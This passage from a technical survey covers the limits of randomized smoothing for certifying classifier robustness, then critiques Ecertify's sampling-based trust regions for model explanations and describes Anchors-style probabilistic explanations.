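That radius still rules out substantial attacks of a different kind. According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of l2 length 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Because l2 and l-infinity balls describe different threats, they aren't comparable even when their radii are equal. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests l-infinity attacks of size 0.15 alongside l2 certificates of radius 0.15, and warns that these certificates may not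 cover all such attacks.

At small half-widths, smoothing is competitive with white-box verification. On CIFAR-10, the best network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at a half-width of 2/255 and a standard accuracy of 83.5%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 91.2%. A ball of that radius contains the box of half-width 2.3/255. Their classifier had the advantage of pretraining on a much larger set of images.

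At 8/255 the white-box result was 35.5%. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reach 8.8% at a radius of 1.75, just above the 1.74 required. They also describe a classifier trained specially for large radii that does better there, so 8.8% is not the limit of smoothing.

### Would a different noise do better?

If the noise is Gaussian and only p is known, no proof can certify a larger hypercube. Its corners would lie outside the Euclidean ball, and for each corner, some base classifier with the same p would give a different smoothed prediction there. Three papers from 2020 examined whether another noise distribution could avoid the factor of √d.

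Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. They prove that the half-width it can certify is at most

(σ/(2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With probabilities of 99% and 1%, this upper bound is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d, so the best noise of this kind could improve on it by a factor of three at most. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. The sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever distribution each term has. Noise drawn uniformly from a hypercube is much worse than Gaussian noise, because it can't certify more than 2√3σ/d.

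In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. The noise must then make an image hard to distinguish from any permitted perturbation of it. A d-dimensional hypercube of half-width w contains at least d/2 perpendicular perturbations of length on the order of w√d, and the noise has to hide all of them. Under their bound, certifying a half-width of 8/255 wherever the probabilities of the top two classes differ by more than 0.5 requires noise with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.09 per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image as the dimension grows.

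*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, which even allows the noise distribution to vary from input to input. It assumes that the certificate uses only the probability of the predicted class and that, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier still distinguishes them after smoothing. Without the second assumption, extremely wide noise would give a huge radius and a useless, nearly constant classifier. Under both assumptions, the certified half-width shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

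For l-infinity distance, the second condition is stronger than it looks, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. It covers two images that differ only in one pixel, which is black in one image and white in the other. Photographs of different objects usually differ in many pixels, so a classifier can lose such single-pixel differences and still work. Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images tolerate more noise for a related reason. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by four, so a 224 × 224 image can withstand roughly four times the σ of a 56 × 56 image. Since √d is also four times as large, the certified half-width stays about the same.

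An experiment by Blum and colleagues is consistent with this. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and increased σ in proportion to √d. The certified accuracy at each half-width hardly changed. But enlarging an image adds no detail, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra noise would reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on fine detail.

Researchers have tried to get around the barrier in two main ways:

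- **Fewer dimensions.** Blum and colleagues suggest compressing the input before classifying it. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary but an attacker can still do damage.
- **More information about the base classifier.** Yang and colleagues mention a method that uses many statistics of the base classifier's outputs instead of p alone, at about 100 times the computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter radii from local Lipschitz continuity.

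A customer can also guard against other kinds of perturbation by changing how the inputs are randomized. Uniform noise works well against l1 perturbations, and randomly masking features protects against changes to a few features.

### How much noise?

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise makes images harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with an unmodified classifier behind a denoiser, using 10,000 samples per image. The figures are certified accuracies.

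| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 7.3% |

The zeros come from the sample size. With 10,000 samples, the radius can't exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

Choosing the best σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, because the theorem requires the same noise throughout the ball and an attacker might move the image to a point where the procedure chooses a different σ. Sun and colleagues prove that σ may vary as long as it is constant within the certified radius. They use another smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice is stable. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of σ and for the image's classification, and each certificate gets half of the permitted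 failure probability. After they fine-tuned the image classifier, this method certified 45.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75 with a single system. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

### A denoiser in front of an unmodified model

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the model recognises noisy images. Ordinary classifiers don't, because they weren't trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, which a customer who can only query the model can't do. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the existing classifier. The theorem applies to the two together as the base classifier, so neither needs a guarantee of its own. The method could defend online image-recognition services, but its results were weaker when the denoiser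 was trained using only queries to the classifier.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images and normally serves to generate new ones. During training, a diffusion model sees images of the form

√a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a depends on the step in the process. Dividing by √a gives the image plus noise with σ² = (1 − a)/a, so one only has to pick the step that matches the chosen σ. Carlini and colleagues then denoise in a single step. The usual repeated steps would take longer, and they also lower accuracy, probably because each one adds new noise and destroys information about the original image.

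Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed retraining. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved the results further by fine-tuning the classifier in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The denoiser estimates the noise slightly wrong, and the remaining errors can cause misclassifications, so the team searched for noise that produces especially harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius.

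| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019, trained on noisy images | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, unmodified classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025, fine-tuned classifier | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so its figures have a sampling error of up to about ten percentage points. The comparison within that experiment is more informative: at a radius of 0.5, the same classifier reached 62% unmodified, 68% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images and 74% with the new method. Fine-tuning requires the weights, so a customer with only query access has to use the unmodified classifier, running a public diffusion model locally and sending the denoised images to the service. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image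 Diffusion Models* (2024) uses text-to-image models as denoisers, which also removes the need for training data.

### Queries, abstention and rounding

In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at more than 1,500 GPU hours, and proposes a surrogate model that estimates the radius with fewer queries. Using 100,000 queries per certificate may be too expensive for a customer who pays for each query.

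Certification needs fewer samples if one accepts a smaller radius or a higher risk of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of samples, the risk of a false certificate and the risk of refusing a robust input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of noise. It reports certification almost ten times as fast, and a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for earlier work. But its certificates are only as reliable as the approximation, whereas the sampling bound holds for any base classifier.

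Predicting a class takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples per ImageNet image. It abstains if the most frequent class doesn't lead clearly enough, which happened for 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can trigger these abstentions without violating the certificate. Near the edge of the certified ball, the probability of the correct class may be only slightly above 1/2. The exact smoothed classifier still returns that class, but the sampled version will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius in which the probability of the correct class stays well above 1/2.

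Rounding can also invalidate the proof, which assumes continuous noise. Suppose a program generates noise only in multiples of 0.001. Around the input 0.5, every noisy value is a multiple of 0.001, while around 0.5004, every noisy value has a 4 in the fourth decimal place. A base classifier that reads this digit can answer A every time for the first input and B every time for the second. Sampling at 0.5 would produce a large certified radius, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.0004. Real floating-point noise is much finer, and an ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this, but the theorem is supposed to cover every base classifier. Rounding after the addition is harmless if the addition itself is exact. For example, if a service converts noisy images to 256 brightness levels, that conversion counts as part of the base classifier.

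## How is an explanation certified over a ball with queries alone?

Randomized smoothing certifies a replacement for the model, so its guarantee doesn't show how far an explanation of the original model applies. Ecertify, the procedure of Dhurandhar and colleagues, samples the original model instead. It searches for the explanation's trust region, the largest ball around the explained input x0 on which the fidelity, 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, is at least θ. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept that finitely many queries can't determine this region for an arbitrary model, so they aim for one that is correct with high probability.

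### The search over half-widths

Ecertify combines a search that proposes balls with a sampling routine that accepts or rejects each one. It works as follows:

1. Query the model at x0. If the fidelity is below θ even there, return −1.
2. Sample inputs that lie inside the candidate ball but outside the last accepted ball.
3. If every sample reaches θ, accept the candidate. The next candidate is twice as wide, or halfway to an upper limit B if that is narrower. At the start there is no upper limit.
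4. If a sample falls below θ, reject the candidate. Take the sample with the lowest fidelity and measure its distance from x0 along each coordinate. Set B to the smallest of these distances that exceeds the last accepted half-width. The next candidate is the midpoint between that half-width and B.
5. Repeat a fixed number of times (ten in the experiments) and return the largest accepted half-width. Stop early if the next candidate is less than 0.1/d wider than the last accepted ball, where d is the number of input coordinates.

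In the small network, the linear explanation 2.5 − x1 has an error of max(|x1|, |x2|), so its trust region for θ = 0.75 has a half-width of 0.25. Suppose the first candidate has a half-width of 1 and the worst sample is (0.99, −0.4). B becomes 0.4, and the next candidate is 0.2, which passes. The search then tries 0.3 and samples only the frame between 0.2 and 0.3, where the fidelity is too low on 55% of the area. If the worst sample is (−0.1, 0.299), the search ignores its first coordinate, which is within 0.2 of zero, and B becomes 0.299. The next candidate would be 0.2495, which is less than 0.05 above 0.2, so the search stops and returns 0.2.

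The rule for B rejects more balls than the evidence justifies. An input at (0.99, −0.1) lies only in balls with a half-width of at least 0.99, so its low fidelity rules out only those balls. But Ecertify would set B to 0.1 and couldn't return anything wider after that. If the search on the small network starts at 1, B falls below the true half-width of 0.25 in more than half of all runs. In two dimensions, this makes the region smaller than necessary, which is safe. In high dimensions, the same rule may account for much of Ecertify's apparent accuracy.

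### Where to spend the queries

Each candidate ball gets a budget of Q queries, and Ecertify offers three strategies for spending it.

The uniform strategy draws Q inputs uniformly from the region. The incremental strategy draws random centres and samples from a narrow Gaussian around each one. It begins with two centres, then doubles their number in each round and halves the number of samples per centre. The adaptive strategy also draws new centres in each round, but after a few samples it keeps only the half whose samples had the lowest fidelity. It then gives those centres more samples and halves the set again until few remain.

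With Q = 10,000, the incremental strategy has 13 rounds of about 752 queries and uses 4,030 centres, while the adaptive strategy uses 574. In a full round, the adaptive strategy takes one sample around each of 64 centres, then three around each of the best 32, and so on, until it takes 62 around each of the last two.

The adaptive strategy is useful if low fidelity near a centre means that even lower values are very close by. But its centres never move, and the standard deviation of the Gaussians is the width of the frame divided by d, so the samples stay near their centres instead of moving towards the minimum as an optimiser's would.

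### The bound and its unknown quantity

Let f* be the true lowest fidelity in the region and f̂ the lowest fidelity among the samples. Since f̂ can't be below f*, sampling errors always make a region look better than it is. Let F(v) be the probability that a sampled input has a fidelity of v or less. Q independent samples all miss the inputs within ε of the minimum with probability (1 − F(f* + ε))^Q, which gives the bound

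P(f̂ − f* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−Q·F(f* + ε)).

For uniform samples, F(f* + ε) is the share of the region where the fidelity is within ε of its lowest value.

Suppose the minimum fidelity f* in the ball is below the threshold θ by at least ε. The ball can then pass only if all Q samples miss the region where the fidelity is at most f* + ε. This region makes up a share F(f* + ε) of the ball, so the probability of a false acceptance is at most exp(−Q·F(f* + ε)). The bound does not cover violations smaller than ε. On the small network, the ball of half-width 0.3 has a minimum fidelity of 0.7, which is 0.05 below the threshold. The fidelity is at most 0.75 on 30.6% of the ball, so ten uniform samples detect the violation with a probability of at least 95%.

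The incremental and adaptive strategies have similar bounds, in which F describes samples from the Gaussian around the best centre. These bounds are strong if a centre lies close to the minimum. For a ball that Ecertify accepted frame by frame, the overall probability is at least the best single-frame bound.

The mathematics is the same as for the violating fraction, but bounding that fraction requires only the number of samples and a confidence level. A claim about the minimum also requires F, and finding F requires knowing both the minimum and how much of the region lies near it.

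Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that the bound approaches 1 exponentially as Q grows, unless the inputs with near-minimal fidelity have zero volume. This is true for each fixed model, but a narrow bump can make F arbitrarily small, so no single value of Q is large enough for every model.

### Two models in 10,000 dimensions

F can differ enormously between models with the same number of inputs. If we extend the small network's case to d inputs and define the explanation's error as the largest coordinate, max |x_i|, the trust region for θ = 0.75 again has a half-width of 0.25. In a ball 0.1% wider than this region, with d = 10,000, a uniform sample reaches the threshold only if all 10,000 coordinates are within 0.25 of zero. The probability of this is (1/1.001)^10,000, or about 0.005%, so a single query is almost always enough to reject the ball.

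The synthetic benchmark that Dhurandhar and colleagues use has the opposite behaviour. They describe a piecewise linear model whose central piece rises at 45 degrees to every axis, and an explanation with a slope of 0.75. The natural reading is

g(x) = x_1 + … + x_d and e(x) = 0.75(x_1 + … + x_d),

because this gives the true half-width they state, 1/d. The error is a quarter of the absolute sum. In a ball of half-width w, the sum reaches dw at one corner and −dw at the opposite one, so the fidelity stays at or above 0.75 exactly when w is at most 1/d.

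With d = 10,000 and w = 0.002, twenty times the true half-width, the sum at the worst corner is 20 and the explanation is wrong by 5. At a random point, positive and negative coordinates mostly cancel. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of w/√3, so the sum has a standard deviation of w√(d/3), or 0.115. A violation requires a sum beyond ±1, which is 8.7 standard deviations from zero and has a probability of about 5 in 10^18. The probability that 10,000 uniform samples include a violation is therefore below one in a trillion. It reaches one half only at a half-width of about 0.0044, which is 44 times the true half-width.

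The other two strategies do no better on this ball. Their Gaussians have a standard deviation of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per coordinate, so sampling from them typically changes the sum by only 0.00002. Each centre therefore gives little more information than one sample, and the adaptive strategy has only 574 centres, compared with the uniform strategy's 10,000 samples.

### Estimating F from samples that found no violation

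To compute the bound, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the fidelities they have already sampled. They use kernel density estimation, which turns a set of values into a smooth distribution by spreading each value out slightly. They replace the unknown f* with either f̂, which they call somewhat optimistic, or θ, which they call conservative.

This is circular, because the estimate comes from the same samples that contained no violation. If the samples don't include the low-fidelity inputs, they contain no information about how rare those inputs are. Even without smoothing, the lowest sample is always within ε of itself, so the estimated share is at least 1/Q. Substituting 1/Q into the bound gives 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for any model.

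In the sum example, with d = 10,000 and the true half-width of 1/d, the lowest fidelity among 10,000 uniform samples is typically about 0.994. Nearly all the samples lie within 0.01 of that value, so a direct count gives a share close to 1 and a bound of practically 100%. But the true minimum is 0.75, more than 0.24 below the lowest sample.

For this model, the true share can be calculated. The table compares the resulting bound with the published estimates for uniform sampling, using Q = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

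| Dimensions | True share F(f* + ε) | Bound from the true share | Published estimate | Published extreme-value bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 | 0.317 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The published estimates also barely change from one model to another. With Q = 100, they are 0.46 in one dimension, 0.46 in ten and 0.45 in 10,000. For an ImageNet classifier, they are 0.48 with one explanation method and 0.46 with another. A real measurement of F should vary far more. The estimates stay almost the same when Dhurandhar and colleagues use the true minimum f* instead of its substitute, so the problem is probably in the estimate of F.

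The extreme-value bound avoids F. It uses the gap between the two lowest sampled fidelities:

(1 + gap/ε)^(−κ), with κ = d/2.

This bound is more cautious, but it is still too high in the sum example, because the true probability of coming within 0.01 of the minimum is practically zero in both ten and 10,000 dimensions. The bound applies only in the limit of many samples. It also uses κ = d/2, which suits a smooth minimum inside the region, where the volume of points with values within ε of the minimum grows like ε^(d/2). In the sum example, the minimum is at a corner and this volume grows like ε^d, so κ should be d.

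The theorem is still correct, but it can't supply a confidence level when F comes from the samples. A user of the uniform strategy can still make a weaker claim that doesn't need F. If the search tests at most ten balls with 10,000 samples each, then, with 95% confidence, the fidelity is below θ on at most 0.053% of the accepted region. This claim would be true even for the ball of half-width 0.002, where the worst error is 5.

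### Why are the synthetic widths nearly right?

In the published results for the sum example with d = 10,000 and θ = 0.75, Ecertify does not return balls that are far too wide, even though samples are so unlikely to find the violations. The figures are average half-widths over ten runs, in units of 10⁻⁴, so the correct value is 1.

| Queries per ball | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | ZO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
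| 10 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted ZO+, a general-purpose optimiser that needs only function values, as a comparison. With a small query budget, the balls it accepts are far too wide, but they approach the correct width as the budget grows. This is to be expected, because the method has to find a violation before it can reject a ball. With 10,000 queries per ball, it took 4,385 seconds, compared with 5 for uniform sampling and 88 for the adaptive strategy.

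The three sampling strategies already return widths below the true width with ten queries per ball. Sampling can't cause this underestimate, because missing a violation can only make a ball too wide. The likely cause is the rule for B.

Suppose the search starts at a half-width of 1. In 10,000 dimensions, almost every input in this ball violates the threshold, so the search rejects the ball and sets B to the smallest coordinate distance of the worst sample. The smallest of d distances drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/(d + 1) on average. This nearly equals the correct half-width, 1/d, but it comes from the dimension and the starting half-width, not from the fidelity. Later candidates approach B from below. Uniform sampling would practically never reject them, even if B were several times too large, so the search ends slightly below B.

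Dhurandhar and colleagues don't offer this explanation. It is an inference from their algorithm and results, and three of their findings support it.

They compared three rules for setting B. In high dimensions, the mean and largest coordinate distances gave widths well above 1/d, while the smallest gave widths slightly below it. They conclude that the smallest distance is the best choice. But of the three, only the largest distance follows from the violating sample. If the search returns balls that are too wide under that rule, the samples are missing the violations inside those balls.

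With 100 dimensions and 10,000 queries per ball, uniform sampling gave an average half-width of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.003. Over ten runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs, as large as the average. This spread is also consistent with the half-width being the smallest of 100 random distances, which varies by about that much. A search that had located the edge of the trust region would give similar answers each time.

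In one dimension, every strategy returned exactly 1 at every budget. A search that starts at 1 would do this, because it would accept the first ball and then reject every wider one.

Widths averaged over ten runs rise steadily with the number of queries for all three strategies, and again at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. If each width came from a single random coordinate, these averages should instead scatter by about 0.3 in the units of the table. Something else in the implementation may therefore affect the widths.

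The code is public in Trusted-AI's *AIX360* (2019), a toolkit for explanation methods, so one could test the explanation by doubling the starting half-width from 1 to 2. This doesn't change the true answer, but if B determines the result, the reported widths in high dimensions should roughly double.

If the inference is right, single runs are less reliable than they appear from the averages. The smallest distance exceeds 1/d in about 37% of draws, and the search can then return a ball that is too wide. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that reported half-widths can differ from the true ones and vary between runs, and they suggest averaging over runs or using more queries. But an average has no guarantee of its own and can't correct errors that the runs share. Taking the smallest width across runs would be safer than averaging.

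### Images, heart records and credit applications

The experiments on real data use two photograph datasets and two tabular datasets. The tabular datasets are Arrhythmia, which contains heart measurements, and HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit. The explanation methods are LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline output among the features. The threshold is again 0.75. For selected examples, the table gives approximate ranges of the half-widths in the published plots across all search methods and query budgets.

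| Data | Features | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 pixels | ResNet-50 | up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | up to 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 pixels | VGG-11 | up to 0.0004 | 0.0001 to 0.0007 |
| Arrhythmia | 195 | Boosted trees | 0.06 to 0.11 | up to 1 |
| HELOC, first example | 23 | Boosted trees | 0.5 to 2 | up to 2 |
| HELOC, second example | 23 | Boosted trees | none | up to 0.008 |

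The regions for photographs are too small to contain other photographs. In an 8-bit image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one brightness step is about 0.004, more than five times the largest half-width in the image rows, so changing any pixel by a single step takes the image outside the region. The explanation therefore can't be reused for another photograph, although the half-width might still help to compare explanation methods.

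Even that comparison is doubtful for images, because the rule for B may have determined the reported half-widths. They are of the same order as 1/d, which is 7 × 10⁻⁶ for ImageNet and 0.0003 for CIFAR-10 when every colour value counts as an input. The true half-widths are unknown, so this is only a reason for suspicion. Dhurandhar and colleagues also had to cut LIME's sample to 100 altered copies for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet to save time, so the explanations they tested there were very rough.

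The suspicion is weaker for the tabular data, where most half-widths are far above 1/d. Boosted trees may also be easier to check by sampling than the sum example, because their output is constant on boxes and jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. A single important jump can therefore lower the fidelity on a large part of the ball. A violation that requires many features to change together could still be rare.

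LIME's regions were typically larger than SHAP's. For the first HELOC example, LIME's explanation had a fidelity of 0.87 at the explained input and stayed above 0.75 over a wide region. It relied mainly on the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of satisfactory ones. SHAP, which usually matches the model exactly at the explained input, ranked an external risk score first for this applicant, and its explanation applied over a smaller region. For the second example, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the explained input, so Ecertify returned −1 for LIME, but it found a region for SHAP. The half-width therefore measures how far an explanation extends at a chosen fidelity threshold, and a different threshold can change which method has the larger region.

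Ecertify can also handle explanations that aren't linear functions. RISE, for example, explains an image with a mask of pixel weights. Dhurandhar and colleagues apply the same mask to each sampled image and define fidelity as one minus the absolute difference between the model's scores with and without the mask. On two CIFAR-10 images, the three strategies converged to similar half-widths.

### Reusing explanations

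A company that explains thousands of decisions could save queries by explaining a few cases and reusing those explanations inside their trust regions. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested this on HELOC. They picked an applicant at random, computed and certified a LIME explanation, removed every applicant it covered, and repeated this until none remained. They needed at most about a tenth as many explanations as applicants, and they report saving 80% of the queries.

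However, most of the reuse is outside the certified balls. An applicant counts as covered if 60% of the features that LIME ranks highest lie within the region. The other 40% can have any value, and the certificate does not apply if any of them falls outside the region. Dhurandhar and colleagues chose 60% because applicants are so far apart that even at 80%, the regions covered almost nobody else. The mean fidelity they measured for the covered applicants was above 0.75. This is useful evidence that explanations carry over between these applicants, but it comes from testing and not from the certificate.

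The 80% saving also depends on how many queries each explanation needs. Suppose 500 explanations cover 6,000 applicants. At LIME's default of 5,000 queries per explanation, explaining each applicant separately takes 30 million queries. The 500 explanations, with up to 10,000 more queries to certify each one, take at most 7.5 million, a saving of at least 75%. But in the tabular experiments, LIME used 1,000 samples per explanation. The totals are then 6 million and up to 5.5 million, so most of the saving could disappear.

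A simpler check is to compare the model's output for a new applicant with what the old explanation predicts. Anyone who wants to explain that output already has it, so the comparison gives the exact fidelity at that input without a ball or additional queries. But a match at one input can be a coincidence. A valid trust region provides more than a single match because it also requires the explanation to follow the model at neighbouring inputs.

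Dhurandhar and colleagues separately tested whether explanations inside a region resemble the certified one. For 22 HELOC applicants, they computed new explanations for other applicants inside the region and for 100 random applicants outside it. The top five features overlapped with those of the certified explanation by 85% on average inside the region and 77% outside. The rank correlation of the features was 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside.

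Both differences are at least about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in overlap is 0.4 of a feature out of five. Applicants inside a region are also more similar to the explained applicant than random applicants are, and similar applicants would probably get similar explanations wherever the boundary was. To show that the boundary itself matters, the test would have to compare applicants just inside it with applicants just outside it.

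### What prior knowledge adds

A guaranteed limit on the model's slope gives a trust region without sampling. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant l in Euclidean distance, the explanation is linear with weights α, and the two agree at x0. Then Dhurandhar and colleagues derive

|g(x) − e(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x0)| + |e(x0) − e(x)| ≤ (l + ‖α‖)·‖x − x0‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The fidelity is therefore at least θ wherever ‖x − x0‖ is at most (1 − θ)/(l + ‖α‖). They propose this region as a starting point for the search, so that no queries go to inputs that are already safe.

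In the sum example, l is √d and ‖α‖ is 0.75√d. The Euclidean radius is then 1/(7√d), and a ball of that radius contains a hypercube of half-width 1/(7d). This is only a seventh of the true half-width, but it is proven, and the ratio is the same in 10,000 dimensions. The bound is loose because it adds the slopes of the model and the explanation, even though the two functions rise in the same direction. The slope of their difference is only 0.25√d, and using it instead gives the exact half-width, 1/d.

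With a Lipschitz constant, queries alone can also be conclusive. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, characterise how many evaluations an algorithm needs to find an approximate maximum of a particular Lipschitz function and certify its accuracy. Applied to the explanation's error, such a certificate would bound the lowest fidelity without any estimate of F. The earlier lower bounds still apply, so the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the dimension.

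In another special case, the model has at most p linear pieces, and fidelity instead measures how closely the explanation's weights align with the slope of the piece that contains the input. Each piece then has a single fidelity value, so once the search has found p different values, all at least θ, the explanation is valid on the entire input space. This conclusion is certain if p is correct and the slopes are exact, but a large network can have an enormous number of pieces.

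### Worst-case and average fidelity

Later work has generally measured an explanation's average error instead of bounding its worst error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 samples within a chosen radius and reports the root-mean-square difference between the model and the explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) defines fidelity error as the expected loss over a distribution of nearby inputs. It defines relevance error separately, using only inputs that get the same score from the explanation as the input being explained. An explanation can have a low relevance error and still have a large fidelity error, because it may fit badly on the other inputs.

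Samples can estimate such averages reliably without finding the worst input, as long as rare errors don't dominate the average. In the sum example with d = 10,000 and w = 0.002, the root-mean-square error is 0.029, which a few hundred uniform samples would estimate well. The largest error in the same ball is 5, more than 170 times as large. As with the violating fraction, the average is informative only if the sampled inputs resemble those that occur in use.

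*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) still describes certification for explanations as something that "barely exists", while the tools for certifying predictions are mature. It proposes certifying an explanation's fidelity and its stability under small changes with conformal methods, which calibrate a threshold on sampled cases.

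## What other guarantees for explanations come from sampling?

Ecertify is meant to bound an explanation's worst fidelity in a ball, which samples alone can't do. Several other methods use samples to estimate how often a statement about an explanation holds. They also use other sets of inputs instead of a ball, usually inputs that share certain features with the one being explained.

### Anchors

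Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule that is nearly enough to guarantee it. For the review "This movie is not bad", which a model classifies as positive, the rule might be that the words "not" and "bad" are present. The rule's precision is the probability that the model still answers "positive" when those two words stay and the other words change at random. A rule A is an anchor if

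P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Among the anchors it finds, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that a random perturbation satisfies the rule.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round it must find the most precise candidates with few queries. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, where each candidate is an arm with unknown precision and each query is one pull. In the simplest version, the algorithm repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Once the first candidate's lower bound is within 0.1 of the second's upper bound, the algorithm selects the first and samples it until its confidence interval lies entirely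 above or below τ. The full method keeps ten candidates per round instead of one.

The number of queries depends on how far the precision is from the threshold. If the number of samples is fixed beforehand, the underlying confidence bound requires about 120 samples to establish a precision of at least 0.95 when 99% of the samples keep the prediction, but about 2,700 when 96% do. The published algorithm uses the same δ in every round, so the chance of at least one error in a long search can exceed 5%.

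In tests on three tabular datasets with three models each, the anchors' average precision on held-out data was between 93.4% and 99.7%, falling below 95% in two of the nine cases. Applying a LIME explanation to every new input gave an average precision between 65.7% and 81.0%. But the anchors applied to few inputs, with average coverage between 1.1% and 28.6%.

### Precision depends on how the other features vary

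The perturbation distribution is part of an anchor's guarantee, and Anchors uses a different one for each type of data. For text, it replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. For tables, it takes the remaining values from rows of a validation set. For images, it keeps some patches and pastes another photograph over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the image distribution is "quite unrealistic", and *GANchors* (2019) proposes a generative model instead. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the official software for text uses a different distribution from the one in the original paper, so the same rule can have a different precision in each.

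Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example in which the distribution matters a great deal. The model has 1,000 binary features and answers 1 when

1000·x_1 + x_2 + … + x_1000 ≥ 1250.

Every feature of the explained input is 1. To guarantee the answer without exceptions, a rule must fix x_1 and 250 other features. But if the other features are fair coin tosses, the rule "x_1 = 1" alone has a precision above 99.9999%, because about 500 of them will be 1. If each is instead 1 with probability 20%, only about 200 will be, and the rule's precision drops below 0.01%.

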